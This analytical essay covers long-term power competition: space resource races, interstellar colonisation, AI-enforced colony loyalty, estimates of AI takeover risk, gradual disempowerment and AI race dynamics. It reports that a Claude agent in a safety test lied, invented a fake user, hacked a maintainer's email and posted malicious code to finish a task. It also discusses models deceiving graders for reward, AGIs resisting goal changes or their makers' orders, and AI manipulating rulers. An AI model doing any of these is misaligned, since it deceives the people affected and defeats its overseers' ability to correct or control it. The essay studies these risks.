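The forum essay describes three stages of competition for control of the long-term future. In the first, rivals use AI or self-replicating machines to compete for the Earth. If nobody wins, they compete for the Sun's energy, and if nobody wins that, for the galaxy. The essay estimates a chance of about 70% that the first stage decides the outcome, about 30% that the second does, and almost none that the third does. It suggests that someone could start building a swarm from asteroids between 2035 and 2060 and finish within 20 to 60 years.

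Its main argument is that latecomers would find it extremely expensive to catch up. Four years after the feedback loop starts, the first mover has about 80 times the collector area it began with, so a rival starting then would have to invest about 80 times what the first mover initially spent to match it. If the first mover spent $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion. After five years, the multiple is about 150.

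These figures imply that the swarm roughly triples every year. If two powers make the same initial investment and triple their swarms every year until they run out of room, a four-year lead gives the first power about 99% of the Sun's energy. A one-year lead gives it 75%, and a six-month lead gives it 63%. Only a lead of several years comes close to total control, so the outcome depends heavily on whether rivals would wait that long to start.

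One commenter on the essay thinks that anyone who can build self-replicating industry in space can presumably build it on Earth too, and that every country with the technology would be racing to expand. At such growth rates, waiting a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow for a century. The commenter also thinks growth could be much faster than the essay assumes. A million-tonne mining colony that doubled every month could reach the mass of Mercury in about four years. Faster growth makes a given head start more valuable, but it also gives every country a stronger reason to start at once.

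The first mover might gain time by passing off its collectors as the power supply for an asteroid mine, or by building them on the far side of the Sun. The essay puts the chance of this working at only about 20%, and even then not for long. Another commenter thinks even that estimate is too high, comparing the gap between today's research and a self-replicating factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Closing it quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to keep secret.

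A completed swarm might not be secure either. A rival could shade it by building collectors closer to the Sun. The first owner could respond by moving its own collectors closer still, and this could continue until the collectors became too hot to work. The contest would favour whoever had the most heat-resistant design, who might not be the first owner.

### Whether a grab in space needs a lead on Earth

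Commenting on the forum essay, Tom Davidson suggested that one country might outgrow all the others before space mattered. In his Forethought essay on that possibility, he also asks whether a country could seize more than 99% of the solar system's energy without already producing more than 99% of the world's output, but he leaves the question open. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if the others realised that letting it take everything would put them at its mercy. But the leader might win them over by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, or a small head start might grow into a large one. Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent, if a country claimed 90% of the solar system while it briefly had 90% of world output.

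A first mover might also try to stop others from leaving Earth, for instance by filling low orbits with sand or ball bearings. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds that this would be difficult. A rocket crosses the dangerous zone in about eight minutes, while a satellite spends years there, so today's debris would destroy only about one launch in two million. Even if satellites broke up in a chain reaction that made orbit 500,000 times more dangerous, 78% of rockets would still get through. Blocking ordinary launches might take around a million tons of debris in the worst possible sizes and orbits, compared with about 15,000 tons of human-made objects now in orbit. Nobody could launch that much quickly or in secret, and rockets could carry shields.

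Better ways to stop launches may exist, though. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* points out that militaries have probably studied how to shoot down missiles while their engines are still burning. A country that could do this reliably could also stop civilian rockets, but it would be close to having a decisive military lead on Earth.

Rivals on the ground could do the same to the first mover. According to CSIS's *Can Space Be Disrupted Like the Strait of Hormuz?*, nearly 80% of working satellites orbit less than 800 kilometres up, within range of many ballistic missiles. Until a space industry could make everything it needed, including computer chips, it would depend on launches that a government could stop. A grab by someone without a lead on Earth would therefore succeed only if rivals failed to notice, disagreed about what to do, or feared war more than the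 swarm. All three are possible, but the essay's 30% looks high for a route that gives every other power years to object.

### Who can reach space now, and on what terms

Nobody has a self-replicating factory on Earth, let alone on Mercury. At the weight Armstrong and Sandberg assume for their collectors, the first square kilometre would weigh about 3,900 tonnes, roughly a quarter of the mass of everything now orbiting the Earth. Google is working on Project Suncatcher, a plan for solar-powered computing in orbit, and start-ups such as AstroForge have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids. These projects are tiny compared with a swarm, but the companies behind them could gain experience and equipment useful later.

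Launch capacity is already very concentrated. SpaceX has put most of the world's payload mass into orbit in recent years, and its owner, Elon Musk, also has an AI company and a solar-panel business. *Outsourcing the final frontier (2026)*, a report on private power in space, argues that the leading firms are no longer just contractors carrying out government missions. In a summary of the report, the Bennett School (2026) explains that Washington is unlikely to restrain SpaceX because doing so would slow the United States in its race with China. Britain had a similar reason to tolerate the East India Company. The report recommends that the American government write conditions on competition and access to data into its space contracts. A government that depends on one company for launches has leverage as its biggest customer, but loses much of it if the company can sell energy or computing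 from space instead.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty or by using or occupying it. The United States nevertheless lets its companies own what they mine there, and the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that many other countries have signed, also permit mining. The boundary between using a place and appropriating it is vague. The Open Lunar Foundation's *Regulation Without Appropriation* describes a hypothetical mining company that announces a 100-kilometre work zone near a telescope on the Moon, which its competitors call a land grab. Nobody has objected to spacecraft collecting sunlight, and under that precedent a swarm of solar collectors could grow gradually. By the time the swarm had clearly appropriated the Sun, its owner might be too powerful to take to court.

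### Why distance might protect colonies

Powers that share the Sun's energy would each need only a small part of it to reach other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg consider fusion-powered probes that weigh 15 tonnes at launch, travel at 80% of the speed of light and deliver a 30-gram self-replicating machine. A complete Dyson swarm could launch two probes at each of 762 million galaxies with about six hours of its output. A power with a fifth of the swarm could do the same in 30 hours. But if the replicator weighed 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit, the launches would take a complete swarm 11,400 years.

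The outcome after the probes arrive depends largely on whether colonies can defend themselves. Under defence dominance, holding territory is much easier than taking it. MacAskill argues in Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Some might trade systems or give them away, but conquest would no longer change who held them. Autocracies and open societies would then remain in roughly the proportions they had at launch.

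Wiblin, in *War in space*, sets out the case for defence, using AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy. An attacker has three main weapons:

- Lasers arrive without warning but cannot change course. Someone firing from the Andromeda galaxy would be aiming at a target's position 5 million years out of date, so anything that moved unpredictably would be safe.
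- Projectiles close to the speed of light can steer towards a moving target. But the defender may see them coming, and only has to push them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them did.
- Invasion fleets have to slow down, so their engines would give them away for thousands of years before they arrived to fight an enemy with all its industry at hand.

Much of this advantage comes from the 2.5 million light years between the galaxies, but neighbouring stars are only a few light years apart. If the defender saw the launch, a projectile from Andromeda at 90% of light speed would give at least 250,000 years' warning. One from the nearest star would give less than six months at that speed, and 16 days at 99% of light speed. *Colder war* suggests that the inhabitants of a solar system would not see such a vessel until it was too late.

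Lasers would still have trouble with moving targets at this range. If a space habitat changed its speed by 10 metres per second just after the light used to aim the laser left it, the habitat could be 2.7 million kilometres (seven times the distance to the Moon) from its expected position when the beam arrived. Planets cannot dodge like this, so people living on one would be much easier to kill than people in scattered habitats.

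The forum essay estimates that a star system with a swarm could hold off an equal attacker using a fifth of its energy, or perhaps as little as a twentieth. The defender can repair damage with local material, while an attacker 100 light years away would wait a century to learn whether its strike had worked. These ratios are guesses and apply only to developed systems. For perhaps the first 20 years, a new colony would have no swarm and little protection, and a rival that arrived soon afterwards might well defeat it.

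Defence looks even weaker near the Earth. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman argues that better weapons, manoeuvrable spacecraft and more detailed tracking all favour attackers in orbit, although the US Space Force could offset this by investing in defence. His argument concerns satellites near the Earth, so colonies around distant stars could still be safe. But it suggests that powers might fight over the solar system before any of them had a distant colony.

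The philosopher Émile Torres thinks that space settlement would lead to catastrophic war. *Thomas Hobbes in Space (2018)* explains that Torres starts from Hobbes's claim that people without a common government live in fear of one another. No government could keep the peace across the distances between colonies, so Torres would judge space settlement by its worst possible outcome and avoid it. Wiblin would reply that attackers lose more than they gain from conquest, so only one who hates the other side enough to accept those losses would set out to destroy it. But one such attacker is enough to start a war of destruction. The frozen mix is therefore most plausible if colonies are dispersed and well armed, and if their rulers want territory or safety more than they want their enemies dead.

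### How the first claims would fix the mix

Suppose only three powers can launch probes, and there are 1,000 star systems to settle. Power A, an AI autocracy, can launch 50 probes a month, while B and C, both open societies, can launch 30 and 20. All the probes travel at the same speed, no power targets a system that another has already targeted, and each power can defend the systems it gets. The table shows how many systems each power ends up with.

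| Rule and timing | A (autocracy) | B (open) | C (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional allocation | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| First come, all start together | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| First come, A starts five months early | 625 | 225 | 150 |
| First come, C starts ten months early | 400 | 240 | 360 |

A treaty that divided the stars in proportion to capacity would make the balance of power on launch day permanent. First-come claims would have the same result if everyone started together, but they would reward anyone who left early, and so encourage all three powers to launch before deciding what sort of society to send.

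A probe's speed could matter even more than its launch date. Suppose C launches first at half the speed of light and A follows a year later with probes that travel 1% faster, which takes about 2.5% more energy per kilogram. A's probes overtake C's after about 50 light years, so C gets the nearby stars and A gets the rest of a galaxy that is around 100,000 light years across. If C, the smallest power, had the faster probes, it could claim nearly everything. A race for distant stars might therefore be close to winner-takes-all, even though defence dominance would protect each colony once established.

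MacAskill also considers an auction, which would favour whoever was richest at the time. Any of these rules could give an autocracy a permanent share in proportion to a temporary advantage. If open societies had been falling for decades before the launch, they would get a smaller share of space.

An open colony with secure borders could still become an autocracy from within. If each of the 500 open systems under proportional allocation had a 1% chance per century of becoming a permanent autocracy, the last would fall after an average of about 68,000 years, less time than light takes to cross the galaxy. Expansion could more than replace these losses while unclaimed stars remained. If each open system founded another every thousand years, they would gain ten systems for every one they lost. Once settlers had taken all the available stars, though, autocracies would gradually replace the open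 systems unless open societies had learned to prevent takeovers altogether.

### Whether AI could keep distant colonies loyal

A ruler on Earth could not govern a distant colony by sending orders, but might govern it through an AGI stationed there. MacAskill suggests that each probe could carry an AGI and tiny general-purpose robots, which would build an industrial base and a radio telescope to receive further instructions. The AGI could enforce the same constitution in every system. Storage would not be a problem, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could in principle hold more than all the world's data.

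If this worked, distance would do little to prevent global lock-in. A dictator who settled other star systems first could fill the galaxy with colonies that followed the same rules even if they never communicated with one another. An open society could do the same with a constitution that guaranteed elections and the right to leave.

Loyalty would be harder to maintain over such distances than on Earth. A colony 1,000 light years away could check its AI only against its own copies, and headquarters would learn about a fault a thousand years later. If the designers had made a mistake before launch, every colony might inherit it.

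Successful copying could also turn colonies against the state that sent them. Suppose a dictatorship sends out AGIs loyal to its founding constitution, then becomes a democracy 200 years later. If the new government radioed instructions to hold elections, a colony's AGI might reject them as forged or treasonous, since its designers would have prepared it for such orders. Its loyalty to the old constitution would then keep the colony a dictatorship, and the new government would be too far away to do much about it.

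AI could make distant colonies uniform without putting them under central control. Whether this favours autocracy depends mainly on who launches the colonies and what they put in the constitution. If builders cannot make AI reliably loyal over thousands of years, the colonies will diverge, and some may become freer than the societies that founded them.

### Who would gain

Space settlement sometimes appeals to people as an escape from tyranny. If defence is easier than attack, even a small open society that left Earth early could keep a permanent refuge, and no autocracy on Earth could complete global lock-in. But the refuge would have to stay free, and the astrobiologist Charles Cockell has long argued that this would be difficult.

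In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty*, Cockell argues that deadly surroundings in space will require stricter safety rules than people have ever had, and that settlers' dependence on one another will give those in charge many means of control. He warns that even the laws needed to protect freedom could become oppressive. In *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State*, he identifies oxygen production as the clearest means of control, since whoever has a monopoly on air, which no one controls on Earth, can threaten everyone's life. *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* adds that isolation is also a danger, because great distances encourage settlements to cut themselves off.

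Cockell does not consider tyranny inevitable, but he told Zeringue (2022) that he prefers to assume it will emerge and to design checks against it in advance. In Space Settlement Progress' *Freedom Engineering in Space*, he recommends producing more oxygen and spacesuits than a settlement needs, which would make it harder for anyone to ration them as a means of control. Settlers would want spare capacity for safety anyway, so this protection might add little to the settlement's costs. AI would weaken it if a single system ran all the oxygen plants, because a tyrant would no longer have to rely on human engineers, who might refuse to cut off the air.

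Crawford and Baxter (2015) argue in *The lethality of interplanetary warfare* that a war of independence could also be disastrous, because societies able to travel between planets control so much energy. For example, a 1,000-tonne ship moving at 30 kilometres per second would hit a settlement with the energy of about 100,000 tons of TNT, roughly seven times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Cockell's argument applies to people, but the first colonies around other stars may contain only machines, such as 30-gram replicators, which need no air. Whether such a colony was free would depend on its instructions, at least until it created people to live there. Its AI could then give those people as much or as little control over their air supply as its constitution required.

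Daniel Deudney, the political theorist who thinks a world government could stay small and federal, opposes settling space. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that expanding into space would make war and oppression more likely. Colonies would develop different interests and perhaps become different species, with no authority above them. The skills to deflect an asteroid from the Earth would also let someone steer one towards it. Deudney would give up colonies and space weapons but keep the uses of space that make the Earth safer, such as scientific research and satellites that monitor arms agreements.

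The planetary scientist Ian Crawford agrees that many of these dangers are real but thinks institutions could contain them. *Interplanetary federalism* (Crawford 2015) proposes a federal government for the solar system that would leave each decision to the lowest level able to make it. Crawford argues that only a federation could protect the colonies' diversity, reduce the risk of war between them and defend individual rights everywhere. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford 2022) offers institutional reforms of this kind as an answer to Deudney.

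A federation is practical within the solar system, where a radio signal takes no more than 22 minutes to reach Mars and about four hours to reach Neptune. It could not work the same way between stars, and Crawford does not propose that it should. The harder problem is that a federation strong enough to stop a colony from throwing asteroids would also tempt a dictator to seize it. It would also have to exist before the colonies became powerful, so states would need to agree to it while they were still competing to settle space first. Deudney's ban faces the same difficulty, because a country that gave up settlement would leave the stars to countries that did not.

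Only a world government could enforce such a ban on everyone, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued that such a government might want to. Once settlers left for another star, it could no longer control how they changed, and their distant descendants might return as rivals. To prevent this, it would have to stop every departure for ever, since a single self-replicating probe could start a new civilisation. It would need to watch everyone with access to a powerful launcher, which would give it another reason to maintain close surveillance at home. A government that trusted its AI to keep colonies loyal would have much less to fear from letting settlers go, so the governments most willing to settle the galaxy might be those most confident that their colonists would never disobey.

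## Misaligned AI causes a catastrophe

A government that uses AI to keep its colonies loyal or to run its police relies on the AI continuing to do what its makers intended. A severe enough failure could let AI systems take control of the world or kill everyone, and no human regime would survive in power. A smaller failure could kill many people but leave states standing, and the frightened survivors might accept either a more autocratic government or stricter checks on AI companies. Human influence could also disappear without any sudden event, if people handed one job after another to machines until even their rulers had little say. A takeover or a complete loss of human influence would end gradual absorption, while a survivable disaster would let it continue but could change the absorption rate *h* for decades.

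### Estimates of the chance of a takeover

Some of the most alarming recent estimates come from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

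In a later interview, Christiano put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. He also puts the chance of superintelligence within that year at one in three, so his estimates imply a 30% or greater chance of a takeover if superintelligence arrives that soon.

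According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), the board member's main reason for his estimate is that developers would quite likely lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion. He thinks no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of working on a superintelligence, so the best hope is that AIs find a solution during the explosion itself. Hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month helped change his mind, as did METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic.

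Christiano also worries that developers reward models for getting high scores, which a model can sometimes do by deceiving whoever awards them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his example, a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute earlier that year. The Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent lied, invented a user to vouch for its request and hacked the maintainer's email. This is good evidence that current agents will sometimes deceive people to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that they would try to seize power. However, a far more capable agent might be dangerous even with no goal beyond its task.

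Other estimates vary widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from current and former employees of leading AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares its expert panel's estimates with those of four leading AI models. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives figures from an older survey of AI researchers.

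| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |
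| Expert panel, median | AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models, median | The same catastrophe | By 2100 | 12.3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Not stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

The four AI models estimated a 0.01% chance of their catastrophe within twelve months, a thousandth of Christiano's figure for a takeover. The two events differ because AI might take over without killing a tenth of humanity. But even if only one takeover in ten killed that many people, his figure would still imply a chance of catastrophe a hundred times theirs.

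Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it could by then match the best humans at mental and physical work. The panel answered in May and June, before the autumn's advances, so its members might now give the second scenario more weight. But even 10% by 2100 is far below a roughly 50% chance within three years, so most of the panel must also disagree with Christiano about how dangerous very capable AI would be.

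*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the 2023 survey's question. The models learned from what people have written about the same question, so their answers are hardly an independent opinion.

### Reasons for doubt

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such percentages and that they lend false authority to guesses. This is a fair criticism of their precision, since there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate. But it applies equally to very low estimates, and governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept even if they refused to name a number.

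Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. Companies may well benefit from making their products sound powerful, but some of the people giving these warnings have left the industry. Common Dreams quotes Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, saying that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. It also reports Hubinger's view that the risk from present models is low, so his estimate is a forecast about future systems.

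A more substantial objection is that AI may never become an independent actor that could take over. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting on their own. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, giving people time to keep control of it. AI's progress since the essay appeared in April 2025 has undermined their doubts about superintelligence more than their prediction of slow adoption.

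The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi thinks that predictions of superintelligence by 2030 are baseless, because nobody can say what operations a machine would have to perform to build one smarter than people. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that the same argument would have ruled out predicting any invention before somebody knew how to make it. He is right, though predicting that an invention will come is easier than predicting when.

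Many AI researchers also worry more about other things. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers which one thing about AI worried them most. Of the 3,718 answers, only 3% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use. The survey took place in the summer of 2024, before most of the developments that alarm Christiano. The answers are compatible with the 2023 estimates, because somebody who sees a 5% chance of extinction might still worry most about fraud or unemployment.

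### What a takeover does to the absorption argument

No regime can last once AI has displaced it. Even if each open society had a 1% chance of falling to autocracy every year, it would take about five centuries for all of them to fall, so an AI takeover this century would almost certainly come first. Someone who agrees with Irving that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone therefore can't give complete absorption more than about a 50% chance.

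If Christiano's 10% were a permanent yearly risk of AI takeover, absorption at 1% a year would have about one chance in 17 trillion of finishing before a takeover. But the risk probably would not stay that high. People would either lose control of AI or learn how to keep it, and if they learned, a takeover would no longer be much of an obstacle to absorption.

Surviving the danger of an AI takeover would make permanent autocracy more plausible, because it would be evidence that people can control advanced AI. Suppose there is a 60% chance that people learn to control it reliably, and a 50% chance of a takeover if they don't. The chance of a takeover is then 20%, which leaves an 80% chance of survival. Given survival, the chance that a dictator could rely on AI rises from 60% to 75% (60/80). The argument for gradual absorption doesn't apply if AI takes over, but its no-exit premise is more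 likely to hold if AI doesn't.

Using AI to make a regime permanent may make an AI takeover more likely. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* considers a superintelligence that protects democracy by refusing any order to abolish it. Such a system would also have to resist changes to its goals, so its makers could not correct a mistake in its design. A dictator who wanted an AGI to enforce a constitution forever would have the same problem. The more firmly the AGI resisted changes by the dictator's successors, the less anyone could do if its goals turned out to be wrong.

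An AI takeover would still determine the long-term future, because the AIs would probably build their own civilisation and could preserve their goals by the same methods a dictator would use. In the Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill argues that anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run must think an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason to have a view on that question but not on whether American or Chinese hegemony would be better.

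If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If all life on Earth died, he puts the chance that aliens would some day settle our part of the universe at around 50%. These are guesses, but they mean that a later civilisation might be autocratic even if extinction ended human autocracy.

### Disasters that leave states standing

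A smaller disaster is much more likely. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If one happens, the panel gives even odds that it will come by 2035. Forecasters most often expect the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks.

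AI may cause several lesser harms instead of a single disaster to respond to. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how such harms could combine into something much worse than their sum. For example, disinformation might reduce trust in elections while automation puts people out of work and cyberattacks shut hospitals. These crises would give a government a reason to watch its citizens, and AI could make surveillance more tempting because it is cheap and can infer facts about people's mental health or politics from data that would once have been useless.

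Emergency powers are the most direct route from a disaster to autocracy, because they let a leader legally bypass courts and parliaments. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) found that in 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of this difference may arise because leaders who already want more power look for reasons to declare emergencies. Erosion also includes changes much milder than permanent autocracy, so the figure is better evidence that emergencies raise the risk of autocracy than of how much they raise it.

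The expert panel's forecasts give a rough estimate of the starting risk. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will. If all eight faced equal and independent risks, these forecasts would imply about a 12% chance for each, or 0.9% a year. This is close to the 1% used above to illustrate *h*, but it is better read as an upper limit, because a country that becomes authoritarian may recover.

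If a worldwide AI disaster raised *h* from 1% to 1.75% for five years, an open society's chance of falling in that time would rise from 4.9% to 8.4%, and about three more of the 90 would fall. The damage would be far greater if the emergency never ended. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government later relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which the public learned about in 2013.

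Disasters can also lead to checks on companies instead of citizens. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress required drug companies to prove that new medicines worked before selling them. An AI disaster might lead to similar rules on testing, outside audits and liability. Licensing is harder to judge because it can keep out reckless developers but also leave the most powerful systems with a few companies that depend on the government's approval.

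The Claude agent's deception on GitHub was minor compared with a catastrophe, but the US government has already restricted AI models without waiting for one. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026, the government used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

A larger incident could be hard to understand while it was happening. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and set people against one another. If a government then took drastic action, ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing an AI attack or officials abusing their power. An autocrat could exploit this confusion by inventing an AI attack to justify emergency rule. Independent investigators with access to the systems' records would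 help against both dangers.

### Loss of influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control permanently even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work. A state that depends on taxing its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It would lose that reason if it could collect its taxes from AI companies instead.

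Competition would push everyone in this direction, because a company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide at once. AI companies could then spend their growing profits to influence politics and culture, making it harder for voters to stop the process. Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century. As that share fell towards zero, people might at first live comfortably on investments or government payments while losing their say over what the economy produced. Later, they might be unable to afford land or energy because machines could use both more profitably.

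Kulveit and colleagues argue that solving alignment in the usual sense would not be enough, because each AI could faithfully serve its owner while competition between the owners ruined everyone. An honest AI adviser could warn a company's director that humans were losing control of the economy, but if the director responded by giving up AI, the company would probably go out of business.

This process would probably speed up absorption before ending it. A government that no longer needed its people would find it easier to stop holding elections, so *h* would rise while human rulers still had real power. Later, the rulers might lose that power too. Even if an autocrat forbade machines to replace him, he would still need them to manage an economy he no longer understood. His orders would depend on the options they gave him, so he might keep his title for centuries without making an important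 decision.

Rivalry between states makes gradual disempowerment harder to avoid, because a ruler who keeps people in charge may fall behind one who does not. An autocracy that already controlled the whole world would have no rivals, so it could accept a less efficient economy. Gradual disempowerment is therefore more likely to interrupt absorption than to overthrow a global regime afterwards.

### Which regimes are more exposed

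The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that autocracies are easier for an AI to capture than democracies. In the United States, an AI seeking power would have to deal with Congress, the courts, state governors, the press and other bodies that can obstruct one another. In a dictatorship, it might need to manipulate only one suspicious man. Harari imagines a security algorithm that warns a dictator that his defence minister is planning a coup. If the dictator believes every such warning, the algorithm can choose who governs with him. To check the warnings, he needs people who are independent of the algorithm, but he might lose control of them too.

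Harari cites as a precedent the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri while Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of what he heard. Tiberius turned on Sejanus and had him executed in 31 AD. Sejanus could not control every source of information, but an AI that handled all of a ruler's messages might. Dividing power among the army, the courts and the newspapers offers less protection if they all use the same model, because one hidden flaw could affect them all.

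Secrecy is a further weakness of autocracies. Officials who fear punishment hide accidents, so the ruler may be the last to learn that a system is misbehaving. The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl disaster two days after it happened, and only after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. In open societies, journalists and courts can expose such failures, but these societies may also learn late about an AI accident inside a private company.

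Open societies have a different weakness, because several companies may race to build the same technology. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winning team's *s* is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between the teams.

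Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ. This is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value of letting the leader win, which is true whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it is therefore Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, that gives a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, so that each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the chance is 80%.

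More teams usually mean a smaller gap between the best two. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A team with no rivals would choose perfect safety. The exact percentages mean little, because real developers can't choose a precise level of safety and some precautions also make products better. But developers do face competitive pressure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes company leaders who fear losing control if they press ahead and falling behind if they slow down. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey about AI and national security, one respondent expected safety to keep losing out to rapid development.

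Theft makes the race worse because it shrinks the leader's advantage. Christiano told Patel that if companies slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. Constantin reports that he also said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Secrecy is dangerous in other respects, but it can make the race safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the race gets more dangerous when teams know more about one another's capabilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much safety to give up.

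A defender of autocracy could reply that a dictator can enforce caution by merging competing laboratories and cancelling dangerous training runs, even if investors complain. Such orders could end the domestic race altogether, which a democracy would struggle to do without a long argument in its legislature and courts. Since 2023, China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, although much of the assessment concerns political content rather than loss of control.

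But the dictator has to know about the danger before he can order caution, and his subordinates may be afraid to tell him. He also has to care more about that danger than about rival states, because merging his own laboratories doesn't end the race with foreign ones. Even if he gives the order, nobody can make him keep to it when a foreign rival pulls ahead.

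## AI progress is paused or stalls and no interrupting event comes

Governments might eventually stop AI development everywhere, or progress might stall on its own. Either would postpone most of the events that could interrupt gradual absorption, since all but a negotiated world government depend on more advanced AI. But rulers could keep using existing AI to entrench themselves.

A halt in AI progress is the strongest reply to the claim that some other event would interrupt the spread of AI autocracy before lock-in completes. The reply builds on Edson Reistad's claim, in *The Front-Running Catastrophe*, that the tools of repression need weaker AI than human extinction does. If so, there may be a range of capability in which AI can make a regime permanent but can't yet transform the world. A halt within that range would lower the event rate *k* without lowering the absorption rate *h*. If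 *k* started equal to *h* and an indefinite halt cut it to a tenth of *h*, the chance that all 90 open societies would be absorbed before an interrupting event would rise from 1.1% to 61%.

For this scenario to occur, AI would have to be good enough for permanent control before the halt began, and the halt would have to last for generations. Autocracies would also have to comply with the halt or be unable to get around it, because one that kept advancing its AI alone might gain a decisive lead.

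### What permanent control needs, and what exists in 2026

A permanent regime would need to see opposition coming, command forces that never refuse orders, and pass power on without changing its aims.

AI surveillance tools already exist. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a June 2026 paper, describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and an international market that spreads the tools well beyond established autocracies. AI companies can refuse to help. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that OpenAI has disrupted some such misuse, and that providers can try to prevent domestic mass surveillance through contract limits and by keeping their models on cloud servers. But a request to design a database or analyse records may look harmless, so filters trained on openly harmful language may miss it. A government could also download a model and run it on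 its own machines.

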